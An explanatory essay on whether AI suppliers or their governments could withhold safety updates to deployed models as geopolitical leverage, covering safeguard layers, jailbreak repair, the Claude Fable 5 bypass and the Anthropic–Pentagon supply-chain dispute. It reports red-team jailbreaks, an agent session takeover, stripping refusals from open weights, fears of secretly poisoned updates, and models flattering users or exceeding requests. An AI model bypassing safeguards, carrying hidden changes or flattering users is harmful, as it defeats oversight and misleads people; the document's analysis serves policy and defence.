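# Withholding safety updates to deployed AI as a tool of geopolitical leverage

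## What it means to withhold a safety update

Companies keep changing AI systems after they release them. Many of the changes add features. Safety updates make the system harder to misuse or less likely to cause harm. Examples include a filter against a newly discovered way around the safeguards, a corrected version of the model, or a warning to customers that the system gives dangerous answers in some situation. A customer who stops receiving safety updates may still have a working system, with whatever faults it had when the updates stopped.

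Withholding safety updates as a tool of geopolitical leverage would mean that the company issuing them, or the government with legal power over that company, provided them only while a customer country behaved as asked. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a case of this with an AI system. The possibility arises because many countries use leading systems that only a few countries make.

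The United States and China hold 90 percent of the computing power for developing and running the most advanced ("frontier") AI, and companies there have built virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A broader count in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) lists 59 notable models from the United States and 35 from China in 2025, and companies made over 90 percent of that year's notable models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the two countries "producer states" and all others, to varying degrees, "dependent states". Almost all dependent states use frontier AI through online services, so foreign firms and regulators decide whether they keep it.

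CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 67 countries with state-backed projects to reduce their reliance on others. A growing number of these projects train models from scratch for fear that foreign providers may cut the country off, but the resulting models all lag far behind the frontier. A recent cause of this fear is a June 2026 US government directive that led the American company Anthropic to suspend two models for every customer. The suspension showed, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* put it, that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight. But losing a model is different from losing the fixes for it, and treating the two as the same quickly leads to mistakes about leverage.

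### Suppliers, deployers and routes of delivery

The supplier is the company that makes a model and issues its updates, and the supplier state is the government with legal power over that company. The deployer is the government, company or other body that puts the system to use. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model on suitable computers. Suppliers often add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, and a new one is a typical reason for an update.

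Models reach deployers by four main routes:

- A hosted model runs on the supplier's or a cloud company's computers, and the deployer uses it over a network.
- A model in the customer's cloud runs inside an account that the deployer rents and administers.
- An isolated deployment sits on a network that the supplier cannot reach, like the "fully disconnected" version of Google's cloud system that Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, offers to customers who want Google's Gemini models in their own data centres.
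- An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, keep and alter.

Whether a developer can withhold a safety update depends on how the update reaches the deployed model, because nobody can withhold what they do not control. A developer who hosts a model can update its safeguards, revoke a customer's access or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists all of these among the powers a developer loses over a copy once somebody has downloaded the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a host can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt one. Some deployers will therefore run unrepaired models because they neglected to install a publicly available fix.

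### The tests

A deployer faces the withholding of a safety update when three things are true:

1. The fix exists.
2. Other customers receive it.
3. This deployer cannot get it, or gets it only after a delay.

The first condition excludes a supplier that is still looking for a fix, though a deployer with a broken system may be unable to tell whether the supplier already has one. The second requires a fair comparison with customers who run the same version on similar terms. Suppliers commonly release changes in stages, so a few days' difference between two countries proves little, and a delay counts only when it exceeds the ordinary schedule. The third excludes a deployer who could install the fix today but has not done so. That deployer is exposed but has no complaint against the supplier. Withholding information counts as much as withholding code, so a supplier that warns all its other customers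 about a flaw and leaves one out has withheld an update from that customer.

Withholding updates is leverage only if a fourth condition also holds: the supplier would resume supply if the deployer, or its government, met a political demand. Supply on these terms is conditional supply. The condition is hard to prove because it is a counterfactual. The best evidence would be an explicit demand, or updates that resume soon after a concession. The target must also know that updates are being withheld and what would restore them, since otherwise it has no demand to meet. Secretly withholding a fix is therefore not leverage, though it may do a lot of damage.

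Some writers use a wider notion. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, discuss armed forces that have built their work around one company's model, and they name "withdrawal leverage" as one way the company gains influence. Access can be "suspended, narrowed, repriced, or delayed", and they argue that this possibility alone changes the bargaining between the two sides, even if the supplier has no ill intent. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) makes a related point about countries: dependence on foreign providers may narrow a government's choices even when nobody applies formal pressure. Both are probably right, since a government that expects trouble may well soften its policy before anyone asks. But from outside, this kind of influence looks the same as ordinary prudence, and almost any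 purchase from abroad would count under the wider notion. A narrower definition that requires a demand misses some cases of unspoken influence, but it gives an investigator something to look for.

The demand may come from a government or a company. A government can restrict exports or impose sanctions, while a company can decide which customers and jurisdictions to support. Companies mostly want money, though, and asking for a higher fee is not a political demand.

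### What withholding is not

Withholding a safety update leaves a model in service with a known flaw unfixed while people continue to rely on it. An access cut-off, such as the suspension of June 2026, instead ends use of the whole service, including its updates. The deployer loses a useful and perhaps vital tool, but does not go on running a faulty one.

A supplier can withhold an update by doing nothing. A kill switch, by contrast, disables a delivered system remotely when someone uses it, and it needs either a channel into the system or a mechanism that the maker built in beforehand.

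A harmful update is a change the supplier sends that may be sabotage or may just suit the supplier better than the customer. Wei and Shu point out that even a beneficial update can alter a model's errors or its willingness to handle certain requests. They want military users to have the right to refuse updates, both by staying on a fixed version and by going back to an earlier one. The obvious protection against harmful updates is to accept nothing automatically, but this makes a missing fix more likely, which is a problem for anyone who also fears withheld updates.

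Commercial end of support usually fails the second test, because the supplier stops writing fixes for the old product and no customer receives them. But if the supplier keeps repairing the old version for customers who buy extended support, a deployer who cannot pay misses a fix that others receive. The supplier is then withholding the fix in the ordinary sense of the word, though the condition for receiving it is payment.

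Denial is harder to separate from leverage. A state or company may keep a capability from an adversary without seeking any concession. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of large US firms a frontier model to find flaws in their own software, under terms that barred Chinese and Russian firms. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that the firms with access roughly doubled the latent flaws they removed, relative to the excluded firms, and likened the restriction to an export control. So exclusion from a model can leave a company's software less secure. But the excluded firms lacked a new tool rather than a fix for an AI system they already ran, and a firm barred because of its nationality can do nothing to gain access.

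A government can turn denial into leverage by granting exceptions. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that selective exemptions make access to models a tool of "alignment diplomacy", in which a country accepts limits on its technology cooperation with China, or makes security commitments, in exchange for continued service. They cite the United Arab Emirates as a state that accepted such terms in its partnership with Washington. That bargain concerned access to American AI in general, but a government could in principle attach the same terms to a safety update.

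### Three invented cases

Suppose a country's interior ministry runs a foreign model in its own cloud account to answer questions from the public. Researchers publish a jailbreak that makes the model give out personal records. The supplier has a new classifier ready within a week and sends it to every customer except the ministry. It leaves out the ministry because the supplier state is in a trade dispute and has told the company to wait until the ministry's country lifts a tariff. This example meets all four conditions, so it is a clear case of withholding a safety update.

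In a second version of this case, no official has mentioned the tariff, and the supplier's lawyers are holding the classifier back because they cannot tell whether new trade rules require a licence for it. The ministry is as exposed as before. The supplier is withholding an update, but nobody is using it as leverage. That would change if an official indicated that dropping the tariff would speed up the paperwork. I expect real disputes to look more like this version than the first, which is a reason to be careful with accusations.

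In the next case, the supplier state sanctions a foreign shipping company, and the supplier closes the company's accounts. The company loses access to the hosted model it used for planning routes. This may be coercion, since governments often offer to lift sanctions in return for a change of conduct, but it is an access cut-off because no unrepaired model is left running. If the company had installed the model on its own isolated network, the model would still plan routes under the same sanctions but would stop receiving fixes. The same legal order can therefore be a cut-off for one customer and withholding for another, depending on how the model was delivered to each.

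Finally, suppose a supplier retires a three-year-old model, giving all customers a year's notice before it stops issuing fixes. A ministry that has not managed to move to the successor has a serious problem and may suspect the supplier's government of causing it, but this is not withholding, because no other customer is getting fixes for the old model either. It would be withholding if an export rule kept the successor out of that one country, because customers everywhere else would have the repairs through the newer model.

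### When the deployer's own government stops the updates

Sometimes the customers' own government, rather than the foreign supplier, blocks updates. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from supplying anti-virus and cybersecurity software to people and businesses in the United States. Anti-virus programs recognise malicious software partly by its signatures, patterns that the maker collects and sends to customers as new threats appear. A program without fresh signatures protects less well over time, much as a filter against jailbreaks does without updates.

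The *Final Determination* (2024) of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security barred Kaspersky from making new agreements with US customers from 20 July 2024. From 29 September 2024, it also barred the company from sending existing customers signature updates or changes to the program itself. The Bureau left time between the two dates so that users could find alternatives. It exempted purely informational services, such as threat intelligence and training, so Kaspersky could still tell Americans about new threats after it could no longer update their software to protect against them.

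Part of the Bureau's case for the ban was that, because Kaspersky is subject to Russian law, Moscow could use the company to "strategically delay or prevent malware signature updates from reaching certain customers". The Bureau grouped this danger with the risk that Kaspersky's software might be used to install malicious programs. Kaspersky disputed the factual basis for the ban and proposed safeguards, which the Bureau rejected partly because they did not address the deliberate withholding of signatures. The Bureau's argument was about what Russia could do, and its published text cited no occasion on which Kaspersky had held back an update. The danger it described was closer to sabotage than to leverage, since the delay would be meant to leave particular users open to attack and would work best if they did not notice it.

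The determination is good evidence that a government will take the withholding of security updates seriously enough to act on it, but no evidence that anyone has used security updates to bargain.

The ban meets the first three tests. Kaspersky had customers in more than 200 countries and territories, and from 29 September its American users could not get the signatures it supplied elsewhere. Yet the supplier was willing, the users' own government had forbidden delivery, and no concession by the users would have restored it. The three tests therefore describe the deployer's situation, and who decided on it is a separate question. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) told users that they could keep the product without legal penalty but would carry all the cybersecurity risk. For those who kept it, the practical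 result was much the same as the one the Bureau feared from Moscow, except that they had three months' notice.

A government could do the same with foreign AI. Woodward and Rogoyski mention reports from July 2026 that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A company that already had the weights might be able to keep running them but unable to lawfully obtain a corrected version from the same developer.

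### The premises of the argument

A supplier or its government could use safety updates as leverage over another country only if five premises are all true in the given case.

1. AI in use needs updates. If a model stayed as safe without them as it was on the day of delivery, a deployer would lose nothing by going without.
2. Someone can hold the updates back. The supplier or supplier state has to be able to keep a fix from one deployer whose model goes on running, and the deployer must have no easy way to get an equivalent elsewhere.
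3. The law allows it. A government needs a legal power that reaches the update as well as the model, or else the company must be free under its contracts to stop supply by itself.
4. The loss hurts. It has to hurt the deployer soon enough and badly enough to matter in a political dispute, without doing comparable harm to the country that imposes it.
5. The target would yield. A government that feels the loss might still prefer to switch suppliers, build its own safeguards, turn the system off or put up with the risk.

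## What safety updates do for a deployed AI model

The first premise is that deployed AI needs updates. A model's weights stay the same until somebody changes them, so a model that receives no updates for a year will answer the same prompts in much the same way at the end of it. During that year, however, people keep looking for ways around its safeguards and sharing what works. How much the model needs updates depends on how often they succeed and how much a supplier can do about it.

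### Which safeguards a supplier can update

Frontier developers put several safeguards around a model so that if a harmful request gets past one, another may still stop it. They repair each safeguard in a different way.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this behaviour is encoded in the weights. To correct it, they train the model further, test the result, and send deployers a new set of weights. This is slow, and the extra training can disrupt behaviour that was fine before.

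Safety classifiers are easier to repair because they are small and separate from the model. A user who overcomes a model's refusals has not disabled the classifiers, as Anthropic noted in a point reported by SecurityWeek. OpenAI combines several kinds. One monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and pauses the answer if harmful content seems likely. Another quickly picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block the reply. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the combined system caught 94.8 percent of high-risk biology cases and 80.6 percent of cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test. OpenAI has to tune the classifiers that monitor internal activity separately for each model, so a deployer on an old version cannot simply use the newest ones.

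Standing instructions, often called a system prompt, are text that the model receives before the user's first message, and a supplier can fix them by editing that text. OpenAI uses the system prompt for its rules on when an agent must ask the user before taking a risky step, partly so that it can change those rules quickly. Standing instructions work only as well as the model has learned to follow them.

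To detect misuse, the supplier looks for patterns across many conversations that no single message would reveal. It can restrict or ban an account that looks dangerous, even before anyone understands the jailbreak. The threat of a ban also makes jailbreaks harder to develop. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, attacked OpenAI's biology safeguards with account bans switched off. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers eventually set off so many alarms while developing an attack that a real attacker would probably have been banned.

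Suppliers also depend on outsiders to report jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that researchers outside such programmes have no safe channel for reporting the most dangerous findings, and describes having to contact developers' staff personally.

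The most thorough update is a new model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's system card for Astra compares their resistance to jailbreaks aimed at severe biological misuse. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the older family, resisted 10.3 percent of the attempts, and Astra resisted 98.2 percent. On cyber jailbreaks, the rate rose from 59.0 to 91.5 percent. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's resistance to jailbreaks without the classifiers it normally runs with, so its customers were probably much better protected than the 10.3 percent suggests. But a deployer with only the weights would have depended on the model's own refusals. New versions also come quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists an October 2026 update to two cheaper GPT-6 models and a further update to one of them on 29 October.

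Some of these safeguards go on working away from the supplier's servers:

| Safeguard | What happens away from the supplier's servers |
|---|---|
| Refusals in the weights | They keep working, but improve only when new weights arrive or the deployer retrains the model |
| Safety classifier | It works if the supplier ships it and the deployer runs it, but retrained versions need delivery |
| Standing instructions | They keep working, and the deployer can edit them |
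| Monitoring and bans | They stop, unless the deployer keeps and reviews its own logs |
| Jailbreak reports | They can arrive by any channel, if the supplier chooses to share them |
| Replacement model | It needs a fresh delivery, and computers that can run it |

An isolated deployment can therefore keep most of its safeguards as delivered, but it lacks the supplier's monitoring from the start. Whoever holds the weights can also weaken the safeguards on purpose. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusals from open-weight models and that users can disable any added classifiers.

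### One repair from start to finish

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The US government responded with the order that took the model off the market. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did next.

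Anthropic reviewed the report to see how much the bypass had made possible. Weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unblocked only requests in the "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which the classifier blocks in case some are harmful. It had made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

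Anthropic then trained an improved classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information that is too limited to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards, and access resumed on 1 July. The 99 percent figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier performs against others.

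The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, so a false alarm usually means a somewhat worse answer rather than none. A ministry running a single model on an isolated network would have no second model to fall back on. Its users would get only a refusal, and it might reasonably hesitate to install the fix.

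Anthropic had the new classifier ready by the time the government lifted its order, 18 days after imposing it. That is probably faster than usual for a bypass the company considered minor, since it had a flagship product to get back on sale. Reports of other bypasses may not get the same attention.

### Grading a jailbreak

Developers and governments had no agreed way to say how serious the Fable 5 bypass was. After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft scale that it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores a cyber jailbreak on four points:

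- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the range of targets and tasks on which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at level 0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example when a fix will take a long time, but not lower it. Anthropic has said it will start deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. The Fable 5 bypass would presumably rank near the bottom, given what weaker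 models could already do.

A shared scale would also help settle whether a supplier is withholding an update. If a supplier took a month to send one country a fix for a level 1 jailbreak, it could plausibly blame ordinary scheduling, but the same delay would be much harder to explain for a level 4 jailbreak.

### An update that gave functions back

Safety updates can also loosen restrictions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and Anthropic did not yet have a more precise filter. Users who asked about their own lab results could get answers from a weaker model instead.

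Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes how the company revised the classifier. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and those about research with both medical and military uses. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut the number of biology-related requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

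A hospital that missed this update would have been just as safe from misuse, but its product would have been much less useful. Staff would have noticed the difference every day, whereas nobody notices an unrepaired jailbreak until someone uses it. Customers who miss a safety update that both fixes vulnerabilities and removes false alarms may notice the false alarms first.

### How fast safeguards break and how fast suppliers repair them

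Early tests of classifiers were encouraging. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a trial in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make a 2024 model answer ten forbidden questions. None found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defined as one that got detailed answers to all ten.

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though the effort required varied widely. For two leading models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to break the biology safeguards of the earlier one and over seven hours for the later one. In another comparison, breaking a single model's safeguards took five hours for biology but only ten minutes for a different kind of harmful request. The institute attributed most of this variation to how much effort companies had put into defences. More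 capable models were not reliably harder to break.

The 2026 results are similar. OpenAI reported in its April system card for GPT-5.5 that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. With GPT-5.6 in July, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each one, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

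AISI's testers had help that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policies and its monitoring model's reasoning, and told them immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers would usually need longer to get past the safeguards, but they also have more time and there are more of them. The bounty programme 0DIN says in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that it already had 11 ways past Fable 5's safeguards when the Amazon report became news. 0DIN sells jailbreak testing, so it has a reason to publicise such a number, but the number is consistent with what AISI found.

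Suppliers can repair a reported flaw quickly. In July 2025, CAISI combined two ordinary software vulnerabilities with an attack on the AI itself to take control of computer sessions run by OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. Between May and August that year, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports about its biology safeguards. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers.

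OpenAI has also measured the effect of a repair. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 percent of a set of cyber tasks under the best jailbreak found, almost exactly the same share as without one. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0 percent of the tasks, and after further repairs it succeeded on none.

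Fixes for known jailbreaks seem to last. When OpenAI tried known jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, it found no material loss of protection, and four private testing firms found no new jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI's own searches found other jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company had to add defences against those. An update protects mainly against attacks that somebody has already found, so a supplier has to keep issuing updates.

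### Whether an unchanged model needs updates

A model that was thoroughly tested before deployment and has not changed since can still become easier to attack, because attackers learn. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes attackers and defenders as evolving together, with attacks becoming more sophisticated as defences improve. If the defender stops updating the model, attackers can still use everything they learn afterwards. AISI's comparison of a ten-minute attack with a seven-hour one gives some idea of the effect. The ten-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour attack required the expert to invent something new. The two models also differed in other ways, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to public knowledge. Still, once someone has published a method that works on an unrepaired model, the next attacker can skip most of the work.

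Time can also make a jailbreak less serious. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic's scale would treat a jailbreak as serious if it had led a model to discover the flaw at that time, when no other tool could. A jailbreak that led a model to find the same flaw today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects it. By the same reasoning, a three-year-old model that will explain how to attack a system may add little to what newer models and public tools offer. This reasoning applies to general knowledge and skills, but not to private data such as citizens' records that a ministry's model can reveal, because no outside tool makes those records less private.

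The need for safety updates also depends on who can reach the model. People can try every new jailbreak on a public chatbot, but a model that ten vetted analysts use on their own files will face few of them and could probably go a long time without a new classifier. However, the analysts' model may also read outside documents in which an attacker has hidden instructions, a method called prompt injection. OpenAI's score for resistance to known prompt injections through search and similar tools rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Analysts still using the older model would be exposed to attacks that the newer one mostly resists, even if every user were trustworthy.

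The premise therefore holds for models that are used by the public or process material from untrusted sources, which covers most uses a government would care about. It is weak for closed systems with trusted users and data.

### Updates that make a model worse

An update can also do harm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. The model had done well in automated tests, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began returning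 users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Smaller losses are common, because a new model rarely improves in every respect. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8 percent of one set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, compared with 11.5 percent for GPT-5.5. It was also more inclined to go beyond what users had asked for in coding tasks, though it rarely did so. Astra corrected the jailbreak weakness and was less inclined to exceed users' requests, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for spotting misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

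Such losses strengthen Wei and Shu's case for giving military users the right to refuse updates. But that right does not make a deployer independent of the supplier. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update within days because it ran the model itself and still had the old version. A deployer who had installed a similar update on its own computers, and then lost access to further updates, would have been stuck with the flattery unless it had kept a copy of the earlier weights.

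## How much control a supplier keeps after delivery

The second premise is that someone can withhold a fix from one deployer while that deployer's model keeps running. Whether that is possible depends mostly on where the model runs. The best evidence comes from a US court dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over what the company could do to a model it had already delivered.

### Hosted models

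A supplier that hosts the model installs every fix itself. It can also give customers different safeguards, because it knows which account each request comes from. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A supplier that can adapt a model to one health agency could probably also withhold a classifier update from one ministry.

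A government ministry would have trouble noticing that its supplier had withheld updates to the classifier that checks its requests. Suppliers usually tell customers which version of the model they are using, but not which version of the classifier. A suspicious ministry could try published jailbreaks on its own system and ask a friendly government to try the same ones. If a jailbreak worked in only one of the two countries, that would suggest withholding but not prove it, since suppliers release changes in stages and models don't answer identically every time.

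Withholding a fix from a hosted customer would be an odd choice. The supplier would have to keep an outdated safeguard running for that customer, and anyone who got into the customer's accounts could then misuse the model on the supplier's own computers. Switching the model off would be simpler, as in the suspension of June 2026.

### Models in a customer's or national cloud

When a deployer rents a cloud account, the model's maker gives a copy of the model to the cloud company, which runs it on its own computers. The deployer decides who may use the model and, within limits, which version. Amazon tells customers of its Bedrock service that model makers cannot enter the accounts where it keeps their models. This stops the maker from quietly changing a model, but it also means two companies must cooperate to deliver a fix. A national cloud, such as Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini set up to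 run Microsoft's cloud services in France, can add a third. Any of these companies can hold up a fix, and they may answer to different governments.

A supplier can easily leave out one country when the model is hosted in the cloud, because cloud companies already offer models region by region and new versions routinely reach some regions later than others. A deployer can compare the published list of models for its region with the lists for other regions, so it would notice a missing model much sooner than a missing classifier. It would find it harder to show that the delay was deliberate. If the maker stopped supplying fixes, the current version would keep working until the cloud company retired it or closed the account. A locally run cloud might keep operating for a while even if its foreign technology supplier withdrew.

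### The Pentagon's fear of a remote switch

In March 2025 the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers. It got them through partner companies' platforms, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

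On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which shuts a company out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. Hegseth made the designation on 3 March under two separate laws, and the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

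Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum justifying the designation. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Two weeks later he told the California court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, partly because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department the company did not object to that use.

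A foreign ministry running American AI could easily have the same fear, and would be less likely to get the supplier to answer it in court.

### Anthropic's account of what it can do

Anthropic answered in a parallel case before the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) makes these claims about a model that the department has installed in a secure environment:

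- Anthropic has no back door or remote kill switch, and its staff cannot log in to change or stop the model.
- The model is static, so it does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot make changes that the department has not approved.
- Anthropic cannot see how the department uses the model or operate any classifier or monitoring system around it.
- Anthropic engineers with security clearances can work on the model only if the department lets them in, and then under its supervision.

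The company concluded that it could influence Claude's behaviour only before the department started using a model, and pointed out that the department tests each model first.

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had offered nothing to rebut this account. Much of it came from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector business, so the supplier was describing its own powers. The government had the installed models, technical staff and a strong reason to contradict him, yet its lawyers relied on his description of the department's testing. That makes the account more credible than a supplier's ordinary assurance to a customer.

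The government then changed its argument. Michael's next declaration, on 24 March, dropped the shut-off and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had secretly "poisoned", and that access to installed models was not the department's real concern. The judge, Lin, took the change as a sign that the original justification was a pretext, but the new argument was technically stronger. Lin accepted that many defence technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, but saw no reason to think Anthropic would.

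### Why isolation leaves the deployer waiting

Anthropic told the appeals court that it could not make "undisclosed or unsanctioned changes" to an installed model, which does not rule out changes that the department approves. According to Judge Lin's order, Claude models cannot be updated like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the department then test the replacement before approving it for use.

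Anthropic can retrain a classifier without replacing the model, as it did with Fable 5. But Claude Gov's only monitoring safeguard records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. So nearly every repair to Claude Gov's behaviour has to come as a new model. The department cannot get the repair without everything else that changed in training, and it has to test all of it.

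The arrangement that stops Anthropic from interfering with a delivered model also stops it from repairing one. If someone found a dangerous jailbreak in Claude Gov, Anthropic could only offer a replacement and wait for the department to accept it. A supplier could withhold the repair by not offering the replacement. Each delivery to an isolated network is made separately for a particular customer, so skipping one takes no special technology. The deployer would know that nothing had arrived, but it might not know that others had received a replacement, particularly if the supplier made special government models that it did not announce.

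In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit also treated future versions as a source of control. According to Bot Mutiny, the court responded to the point that there was no kill switch by observing that Anthropic shapes Claude through training in each new version. It added that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges were concerned with restrictions that Anthropic might train into a model, not with fixes it might withhold, but both concerns arise because even a customer with full control of its current model will eventually want the next one.

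The Pentagon is in a stronger position than most deployers would be. It could test new models thoroughly, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. He also ordered the company to keep providing its services for up to six months while the department moved to a replacement. A foreign government could not give an American company that order or threaten it with the Defense Production Act.

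### The state of the two cases

On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It set aside the designation under the first law, section 3252 of the military code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin found that an open disagreement over contract terms was not such a risk. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The ruling leaves the department free to choose another vendor.

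The designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went directly to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, and noted that Anthropic admits training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, criticises the majority in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for treating openly stated licence terms like sabotage.

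The two rulings can stand together because the laws define the risk differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The second designation therefore still excludes Claude from the department's supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court probably would.

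If other governments adopted the majority's reasoning, they could find a supply chain risk in almost any foreign model, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests and decides what the next version will refuse.

### Open-weight models

A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. It can take down its own download page, but other websites and users will still have the files. For the same reason, once a corrected version is public, people in an excluded country can usually get it from someone else.

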